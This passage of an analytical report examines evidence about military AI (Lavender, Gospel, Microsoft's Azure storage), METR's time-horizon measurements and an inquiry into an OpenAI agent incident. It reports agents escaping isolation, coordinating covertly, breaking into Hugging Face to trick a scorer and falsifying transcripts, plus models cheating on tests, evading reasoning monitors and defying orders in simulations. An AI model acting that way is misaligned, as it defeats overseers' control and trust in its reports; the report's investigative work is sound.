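The program's existence is therefore well supported, but the numbers that diplomats and campaigners quote most often still depend on the officers' testimony. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, similarly says that nobody could fully judge the claims without access to the army's systems, though it accepts that the Lavender reporting challenged many assumptions. Its author had earlier argued that Gospel played a limited role in targeting.

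### Gospel

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings as targets. +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on it in November 2023 in *A mass assassination factory*, using accounts from current and former intelligence officers. An extract in Longreads (2023) describes a system that could generate targets almost automatically and far faster than before.

The army's own publications support the insiders on this point. Human Rights Watch found articles on the army's website from 2020 and 2023 that describe a tool closely resembling Gospel, and the later one names Gospel. Israeli officers have also said publicly that their digital tools generate as many targets in days as the army previously found in a year. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), from the international law blog Opinio Juris, likewise notes that the army does not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale.

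There is less evidence of how Gospel selects buildings than of how Lavender works, but Human Rights Watch thinks Gospel probably uses the same kind of machine learning. Intelligence analysts quoted in the press said that Gospel also proposed "power targets", civilian buildings that the army bombed so that the public would put pressure on Hamas.

### Data left in a website

In May 2024, Human Rights Watch researchers found what appeared to be operational data in the publicly accessible source code of the Israeli army's evacuation website. The army had divided Gaza into 620 blocks. For each block, the code contained population figures, information about civilian movements and the army's presence, a running total of attacks, and the surnames of the largest extended families.

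The researchers dated the data by mapping the army's positions, which matched those of mid-November 2023, when Israeli forces controlled most of northern Gaza but had not yet entered Khan Yunis. They also found that the population figures were consistent with a census from about ten years earlier. An officer who used those figures to estimate the number of civilians in a block could have been badly wrong, especially after more than a million people had received orders to leave the north.

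Human Rights Watch could not definitively confirm where the data came from or what the army used it for. The data resembled press descriptions of a system that tracked evacuation through mobile phones, but the researchers had no testimony from an officer about whether anyone consulted it before a strike. The Lavender investigation, by contrast, had sources who described daily practice, but outsiders still cannot examine the program's data. The two kinds of evidence would be strongest together, for example if an officer could say how his unit used the population figures.

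### Phone calls on Microsoft's servers

In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and on internal Microsoft documents leaked to The Guardian.

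The documents suggest that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025. The reporters described this as equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio, a figure converted from the amount of storage rather than counted from recordings. It works out at about 58 megabytes an hour, a common size for music files, but phone calls can take up far less. The reporters could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. According to Israeli sources, "a million calls an hour", the figure in the headline of TRT World's *Israel uses Microsoft to store “a million calls an hour”*, was the project's goal.

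The most serious claim, that Unit 8200 used the stored calls to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza, depends on testimony from three Israeli intelligence sources. The leaked documents do not appear to state the project's ultimate purpose, but they record plans to move up to 70% of the unit's data, including secret and top secret material, to Azure.

For its first review of its work for the Israeli military, Microsoft interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft (2025) announced in May 2025 that it had found "no evidence to date" that the military had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. The same statement acknowledged that the company could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers. The review also relied on employees being frank. According to the Institute for Human Rights and Business' *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine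 conflict*, employees in Israel appeared to understand the project's military purpose, but this had not come up in the first review.

After the August report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of The Guardian's reporting, including the military's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft therefore ended some cloud storage and AI services to a unit in Israel's defence ministry. Smith thanked The Guardian because some of its sources were outside the company and had information that Microsoft could not access.

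Microsoft's findings are unusually strong corroboration because the company had an interest in finding nothing. They also contradict the Israeli army, which had told the reporters that Microsoft played no part in storing or processing its data. But the reviewers read only Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts and emails. They did not open the military's files, citing customer privacy, so the review does not show what the recordings contained or whether officers used them to plan strikes.

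The surveillance may also have continued elsewhere. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the army responded to the newspaper.

In May 2026, the head of Microsoft's Israeli business stepped down after an internal investigation into its work with the defence ministry, according to an Israeli press report cited in The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026). Microsoft closed the inquiry on 4 June. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company leaves the findings unchanged and promises stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, but doesn't mention the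 departures. Microsoft continues to supply the ministry with software, cloud services and AI services such as translation.

Davies and Abraham (2026) wrote in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* that the initial findings showed that Unit 8200 had violated Microsoft's terms of service. Microsoft has publicly referred only to evidence that supported parts of the reporting. Researchers who cite the case should distinguish between these two claims.

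### Checking an insider

Reporters first need to establish a source's position, because it limits what the source can know. B. could describe his own 20-second checks from experience, but he may have known the 10% error rate only because someone told him the test result. Reporters can confirm a source's position through service records, photographs or colleagues, but they should also ask how the source learned each fact.

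A second source helps only if that person learned the fact independently. Four officers who remember the figure of 37,000 may all have heard it at one briefing. Their accounts would then show that someone gave the figure, but not that it was right. The Lavender article makes some of this easier to judge by stating how many officers supported particular claims. It also reports disagreements, such as whether the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

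Documents can correct dates and amounts that people misremember, but someone may have forged them or leaked only the most damaging ones. A reporter can compare the documents with known events, as Human Rights Watch did with the army's positions, or ask a second insider whether the format and names look right.

The right to reply gives the army or company a chance to correct mistakes before publication and produces statements that others can test later. Microsoft's "no evidence" statement and the army's denial of any work on data storage both became less credible after Microsoft searched its own records.

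Sources' motives matter too, though a motive to speak does not make an account false. B. said he gave the interview partly because he thought killing so many Palestinians would endanger Israelis in the long run. He also defended Lavender, saying he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative. People rarely invent admissions like that, but officers who took part in the bombing have a reason to shift some of the blame onto a machine or their commanders.

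### The risks of speaking, and what the law covers

The details that make an account convincing can also identify the person who gave it. If a source describes adding 1,200 names in one day, colleagues may know who it was. Reporters can remove a date, rank or unit to protect a source, but readers then have less to judge the account by.

Employees who object openly can lose their jobs. Microsoft fired two who had protested against its work with Israel, according to TRT World's *Microsoft disables Israeli defence ministry's use of its cloud, AI services*. Sources also alleged that the company had ignored or reassigned staff who raised ethical concerns internally. Microsoft now has an anonymous channel for such concerns. It may help managers learn of problems sooner, but the reports go to the company, not to the public.

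People who leak military secrets can go to prison. In 2011, an Israeli court sentenced Anat Kamm, a former soldier, to four and a half years for passing classified documents to a Haaretz journalist, though the Supreme Court later reduced the sentence. In the United States, Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, received a 45-month prison sentence in 2021 for leaking documents about drone strikes. He had pleaded guilty under the Espionage Act, which has no exception for disclosures in the public interest.

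American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report to officials. The Military Whistleblower Protection Act covers service members who go to Congress, an inspector general or their chain of command. A separate law gives employees of defence contractors similar protection. Neither covers someone who gives a classified targeting file to a newspaper or a casualty recorder. Most civilian federal employees may give the press evidence of wrongdoing unless it is classified.

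Laws on AI leave a similar gap. California's frontier AI law of 2025 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic risk to the authorities or within their company. It defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the law probably would not protect an engineer who reported concerns about a lawful military use of a model.

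The European Union's AI Act extends whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the act, but it exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes. An employee at a data centre in the Netherlands might have a better case under data protection law, which the EU's whistleblower directive also covers, provided the evidence was not classified.

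## Measuring the capabilities of frontier models

Some of the general-purpose models that armies now build into their targeting software are also commercial products, so outsiders can test these models even though they cannot test the software itself. Anyone with an account can give one a task, count how often it succeeds and publish the method so that others can repeat the test. Findings based on testimony or leaked files can rarely be repeated in this way. However, test results only show what a model can do under test conditions, which usually have little in common with those in a military headquarters.

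### What each level of access permits

Most testers use the public product, which usually has filters that refuse dangerous requests. They can run the same test on competing products and repeat it a month later, though a company may have changed its model by then. They cannot test models that a company keeps for its own staff.

Open-weight models are easier to study because the company publishes the trained model and anyone can run a copy on their own computers. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026), a paper for the European think tank cep, states that Russia's military currently depends on open-weight civilian models from other countries. A monitor can download and test the same models, but not the versions that Russian developers have adapted.

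Evaluators with pre-release access get a model before customers do, sometimes along with information that customers never receive. The nonprofit METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 this way in 2025. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used AI to review the reasoning that GPT-5 wrote out during the tests. METR judged that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its results were not misleading, though METR had to take those answers partly on trust. METR also assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release in November 2025 (METR, 2025).

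Outside monitors learn the most from a developer's internal records. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says they had access to data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. The researchers estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI, but called that number very uncertain.

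Tests of public models alone could not have established this. The blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times, while METR's calculation on the same company index came to 1.9 times because it included models not yet available to customers.

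The public can check very little of this. According to Infobae, Anthropic had the right to censor confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should. Access like this also depends on company policy, including the "employee-like" access that Anthropic says it is giving six METR staff, according to Mother Jones.

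### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains the reasons for using it. Models often seemed to have the skills for each step of a task but struggled to carry out many steps in sequence, and the time a task took human experts strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

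METR starts with more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result. METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. According to a review on the programming blog emptysqua.re, the professionals earned extra for speed or success, and failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours.

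METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of one times four). For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

Next, METR connects the model to software that lets it use tools, and adjusts the set-up using a few practice tasks. It then runs the model six times on each task in the main suite, about 1,000 runs in all. Programs and human reviewers look for runs in which the model passed by cheating, for example by altering the test that scores its work. The whole process takes one to two weeks or more, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. This is partly why some models never get a published figure.

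Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. A logistic curve, the usual choice for outcomes that are either success or failure, can be written as:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 H − log2 t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, H is the 50% time horizon and b is the slope. When t equals H, the part in brackets is zero and p is one half. Because the formula uses a logarithm, going from one hour to two makes the same difference as going from eight hours to sixteen. The larger b is, the more sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

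The time horizon measures how long a person would need for a task, though people often misread it as how long a model can work alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At a 50% success rate, a model's chance of success still varies from task to task. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

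### A worked example with Claude Opus 4.5

METR's late-2025 figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

Two points are enough to calculate the slope, b. At 27 minutes p is 0.8, so the odds of success are four to one and, by the formula, b(log2 289 − log2 27) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386. The difference between the two logarithms is 3.42, so b is 1.386 / 3.42, or about 0.41. This means that each time the task doubles in length, the odds of success fall by about a third.

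For a 16-hour task, t is 960 minutes. The difference between the logarithms is then −1.73. Multiplying this by b gives about −0.70, so p is 33%. The same calculation gives the other values in this table.

| Length of task for a person | Predicted success, Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The gradual slope matters because a system that fails one time in two, or one in five, is useless for many military purposes. Extending the curve to 99% success shrinks the horizon to about seven seconds. That number shouldn't be taken literally, since the fit is least reliable at the extremes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But the calculation shows how little one can infer about reliability from a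 horizon of nearly five hours. Marcus made the same objection in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* to coverage of a later model, whose headline figure also referred to 50% success on software tasks.

METR (2026) reports that expanding its task suite in January 2026 raised its time horizon estimate for Opus 4.5 by 11%, to about 320 minutes, and for GPT-5 by 55%. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Anyone comparing horizons should therefore check that they come from the same version of the suite.

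### Where the scale ran out in 2026

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, a tester needs tasks the model usually completes and tasks it usually fails. By early 2026, METR was running out of hard tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

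METR put the next record holder, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, but had only five tasks that long, so one changed result would move the success rate on them by 20 percentage points. METR now warns on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

Cheating caused an even larger uncertainty. In June 2026, METR's figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model had cheated. A model that cheats on a task may or may not have been able to solve it honestly, so counting those runs as failures can understate its ability and counting them as successes can overstate it. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, or roughly a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

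The human times are uncertain as well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in those times, as large as the usual difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is a blog post with code largely written by AI, but the stable doubling time makes sense, because an error that affects all models equally shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. The analysis does not rule out an error that grows with the length of the task, which could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people.

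METR published new results on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on work relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information as reporting that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both numbers are second-hand, but the doubling time is safer to quote because values at the top of the old scale could be far off.

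The models did much worse when the task required judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train models heavily on coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Training them is much harder when nobody can quickly tell which answer is right.

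### Test scores and everyday work

Internal figures from AI companies suggest that the horizons overstate what models do in ordinary use. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's AI agents completed 46% of research assignments that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March 2026. They completed 35% of assignments that would take four to eight hours.

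As a rough estimate, the formula predicts that a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a slope like that of Opus 4.5 would complete about 82% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's figure of 46% is far below that, although it is self-reported and the company's researchers may not have used their best model every time.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared time horizons, the length of tasks that AI models can complete at a given success rate, in real work and on tests. At 80% success, he put the horizon for real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting upward for unclear assignments and faulty tools, and at nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on test scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the difference arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well may need only a tenth of the time. Even after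 correcting for a full factor of ten, the test-based estimates would be three or four times too high.

OpenAI's results also vary a great deal by type of work. The agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, but in only 25% when writing the software that serves models to users. Since the rates differ this much between neighbouring jobs in a single company, civil society monitors should be very careful about applying either one to a different profession, such as intelligence analysis.

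In July 2026 METR tried a second measure, which compares costs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which spending on a person and spending on an AI produce the same improvement. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Reaching the maximum score is harder on a graded measure like this than on a list of tasks, but so far the measure covers one contest, and the figures for human costs come from two contributors and an AI's estimates.

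### What Epoch AI measures without permission

Epoch AI can do much of its work without requesting anything from AI companies. Its Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Single benchmarks stop being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, and different models have often been tested on different benchmarks. To build the index, Epoch AI estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. If one model has been tested only on an easy benchmark, another only on a hard one, and a third on both, the third model's scores make it possible to compare the first two.

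The points mean little by themselves, so analysts mostly use the index to track the rate of progress. Epoch AI estimates that the index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on OpenAI's figures. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The two figures cover different periods and may include different models, so the gap between them is not good evidence that OpenAI is speeding up.

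Naam's rule of thumb is that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At fourteen points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's trend. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule comes from the same models METR measured, and both METR and the benchmarks favour tasks with checkable answers.

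Epoch AI also estimates the power capacity of AI data centres from satellite images. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, and the cooling units that remove it stand on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph them. If an image showed 100 units that could each remove two megawatts of heat, the site could cool up to 200 megawatts of computers, or 160 if a fifth of the units were spares. Building permits and company announcements help check these estimates, and a series of images shows when new halls were finished.

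These estimates are the closest that monitors of AI get to traditional arms inspection. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under a Cold War missile treaty told apart two Soviet missiles that looked alike from outside by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Trained experts from both sides could check such a measurement against an objective standard. The paper argues that no comparable method exists for predicting whether an AI system will behave harmfully.

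A satellite image of a data center shows roughly how many computers a company could run there, but not what they are doing. A data center that trains a chatbot looks the same as one that processes drone footage for an army, and the same data center may do both in one day. Power estimates based on these images are therefore useful for judging which companies have enough computing power to train the next frontier model, but they are of very little use for identifying military work.

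### A government institute and outside researchers on the same model

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test by outside researchers of how much the model can work out without writing down its reasoning, where a monitor could read it. Using their own tasks, the researchers estimated that its 50% time horizon under these conditions was between eight minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had estimated 30 minutes from mathematics alone.

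Two groups using different tasks got similar answers, which is reassuring, but the outsiders' range is so wide that many values would have fallen within it. The outsiders also had trouble setting an upper limit because Astra solved nearly every task they gave it. The same researchers had used data up to April 2026 to predict that this kind of horizon could exceed seven minutes by 2028, and their forecast was out of date within months.

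A government institute has a larger advantage when the test concerns something dangerous. A customer who asks a model to plan a cyberattack is mostly testing the model's filter. To measure the underlying ability, an evaluator needs a version without the filter, and a company has good reason to give a government that version before giving it to a stranger. The public then depends on what the institute publishes, much as it depends on METR for the redacted evidence from Anthropic.

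Better access does not help if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. According to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company's documentation acknowledges that the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor did. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Behaving differently under testing is a serious problem for tests of what a model tends to do, including how it behaves in a crisis, but a smaller one for tests of ability, since a model cannot fake a correct proof.

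### Frontier models in simulated crises

The tests closest to questions of war put models in charge of imaginary countries. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, summarised by Fujimoto and Benz, five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, made military or foreign policy decisions. They could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model described the consequences of each move. All five showed statistically significant escalation at the start, sometimes with sudden jumps that were hard to predict. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and violent or nuclear escalation was rare, though it occurred with most of the models.

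Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 newer models, including Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. In their simulations, models deceived people and took catastrophic actions without being told to, and some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Better reasoning did not reduce the risk, which suggests that greater capability alone will not solve the problem.

In a 2026 study described by Küsters and Conradie, Kenneth Payne placed GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in simulated nuclear crises. The models deceived their opponents and reasoned about what the other side believed. None chose to accommodate the opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure, and some games included strategic nuclear attacks. Crises escalated faster when both sides' threats were highly credible. Deterrence theory predicts the opposite, because a country that believes a threat should be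 more careful.

The main objection to all three studies is that their games do not reflect how militaries are known to use frontier models. In the games, the model makes decisions alone, as if it were a president, while the known military uses are closer to staff work, such as summarising reports, translating orders and ranking possible targets. A model that escalates when playing a president may be harmless in staff work, or dangerous there for different reasons.

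The rules of the game also affect the result. A model given a list of moves that includes a nuclear strike may treat the strike as a normal option. Its training data includes many thrillers and strategy textbooks in which crises get worse, and if it identifies the situation as fictional, it may continue the story in the same way. To find out whether models are more warlike than people, researchers would need people to play the same game under the same rules. The results also become outdated quickly, since armies may already be using successors of the models in these studies.

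Küsters and Conradie accept that the games may not carry over to real operations, but argue that they support the more limited conclusion that general-purpose models do not develop restraint automatically. This conclusion is fair and gives an army good reason to test a model before letting it advise anyone in a crisis.

The next step in their argument is weaker. They write that evidence from real combat echoes the simulations, and that it appears "increasingly certain" that Claude identified the school in Minab as a target. They cite a Substack post and a Guardian article whose headline says that AI "got the blame" for the bombing and that the truth is more worrying. Better-sourced accounts point to an outdated target record. Whatever Claude contributed, the fact that one language model escalated a fictional nuclear crisis is not evidence that another identified a school as a target.

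### Military functions outside the public tests

Several features of METR's tasks make them a poor guide to war. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones. None of the tasks involves other agents to cooperate or compete with, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. An army faces an enemy who hides and deceives, it has limited ammunition and time, and it cannot undo a strike.

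Time is also the wrong measure of difficulty for many military decisions. The 20-second check of Lavender's targets is short enough to fall well within the time horizon of any recent frontier model. It was hard to get right because the officer lacked information, such as who was carrying the phone, and a longer time horizon would not provide it.

METR's horizon, Epoch AI's index and the crisis games all leave out most of the work in a kill chain. They do not measure how often a system

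- matches a phone or a face to the wrong person,
- underestimates the number of civilians in a building,
- passes on a target record that is out of date,
- ranks a weak target above a well-documented one, or
- mistranslates an intercepted message in a way that changes who looks like a fighter.

Armies and their suppliers may test some of these functions in secret, and the press has reported a few results, such as the 60% accuracy of Maven's early tank recognition. A leaked percentage is much less useful than a published test, because outsiders cannot see which images the testers used or repeat the test on the next version.

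The public tests also provide little evidence about how well people and software work together, which is the arrangement armies say they use. Küsters and Conradie point out that people tend to rely too much on automated advice, especially under stress, and that language models present wrong answers in the same fluent prose as right ones. A model that is correct 95% of the time could therefore make a team perform worse if its errors are hard to notice. An evaluation would have to compare analysts alone, the model alone, and analysts with the model under realistic time limits, all on the same cases.

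Outsiders could build some of these tests without secret data. To test whether a model notices out-of-date records, a monitor could write 1,000 fictional target files, each with an old description of a building, a recent satellite image and some public web pages. In ten of them, the building has since become a school or a clinic. Suppose the model flags nine of those ten but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the other 990. The reviewer then gets about 59 warnings, of which nine are real. At three minutes each, checking them takes almost three hours, and a reviewer under pressure may begin to dismiss them unread. The test would need to report the false alarm rate as well as the detection rate, because a high detection rate alone could make an unusable system look good.

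A result from invented files would apply only to the public version of the model. The army's version may run with different instructions, older maps or additional training. But an army could run the same test on its own records and publish the two error rates without revealing any targets.

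## Investigating incidents and checking companies' commitments

Unlike a model test, which begins with a task chosen by an evaluator, an incident investigation begins after a model has done something its developer did not intend. Most of the evidence is on the developer's servers, and outsiders can usually read it only by invitation. Monitors can also compare companies' promises with their known conduct. They need no invitation for this, but they rely heavily on what the companies publish.

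### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran as agents, meaning that each copy of a model used software tools to work through a task without a person directing each step. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. Some got around these limits, communicated through an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

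Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and announced this a day later, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to study how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own technical report.

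METR and Redwood both host the outside report, but it describes a single investigation by three people, so it counts as one finding. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, took part as a METR contractor.

### Six days on OpenAI's premises

The three researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice. They received new records during the first and third visits, and spent the second analysing what they already had.

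| Visit | Records available | What the researchers could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80 transcripts and 150,000 message-board entries at first, then about 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million entries | Nothing with confidence, partly because the full message board arrived late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | About 285 transcripts and all the entries | How agents reasoned and what kinds of message they sent, but from a minority of the relevant activity |
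| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts and all the entries | The main sequence of events, the scale of the attack, and that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts |

A transcript records one agent's actions and written reasoning. Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files, and the researchers reconstructed more than 70,000 complete messages and files from them.

A report based on the first two visits would have been much weaker, because OpenAI had picked the first roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and it later calculated that they covered only about 30% of the agents' relevant activity. On 3 August, the researchers offered OpenAI a choice between supplying broader records and publishing sooner with the gaps clearly stated. OpenAI chose to publish sooner because collecting the records would take a long time, but it had assembled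 a more complete set by 12 August anyway.

Wijk and colleagues checked that set by drawing 100 messages at random and having AI agents search for who wrote each one. The search found the exact action that produced 93 of the messages and linked all but one of the others to an agent in the set. The researchers concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. One failure in a sample of 100 is consistent with up to about 5% of the activity coming from outside the set, so "well over" is slightly too confident, but the set was clearly close to complete.

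### The number of agents and their apparent motive

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. The researchers got the figure of 700 by using an AI model to sort the transcripts, and it includes agents that only helped prepare the attack, for example by looking for exposed login details. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

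The inquiry changed the public account of the motive. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) had reported that the agents were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. The transcripts mainly suggest that the agents wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many of them had tasks they could not complete as instructed. They had found another way to produce the right answer, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check, so the break-in did not help them cheat.

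OpenAI's own summary still calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, though it also describes the reasoning about the scorer. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better could stop agents from stealing them, but would not stop agents that are trying to interfere with the scoring.

### What OpenAI controlled

OpenAI set the dates and agreed seven questions with the researchers. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. That is a fair question, and the impossible tasks clearly contributed. But the seven questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether similar incidents had happened before, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or how well the company had responded.

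METR's standard for a full inquiry is much higher, and includes tracing misbehaviour back to particular training runs and checking whether the planned remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower inquiry could provide basic facts sooner. The six-day inquiry at OpenAI was of this narrower kind.

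OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text. It commented on three drafts, and the researchers changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. OpenAI limited them to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and removed some context about how the main model had been trained. The researchers kept the right to describe the general terms of their access and to state whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description. They wrote that OpenAI had not done so, except where the report notes it.

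That statement is useful, but the researchers also had a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues say in a footnote that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry influenced judgement calls during drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

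### What the researchers could not check

The researchers could not question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had no transcripts from 13 to 19 July, when agents went on to compromise some of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough access to alter it. The researchers thought tampering was unlikely but could not rule it out.

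At least 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had successfully disguised. The researchers found only small, obvious trials, but more skilful tampering would have been harder to spot, so this is weak evidence that there was none.

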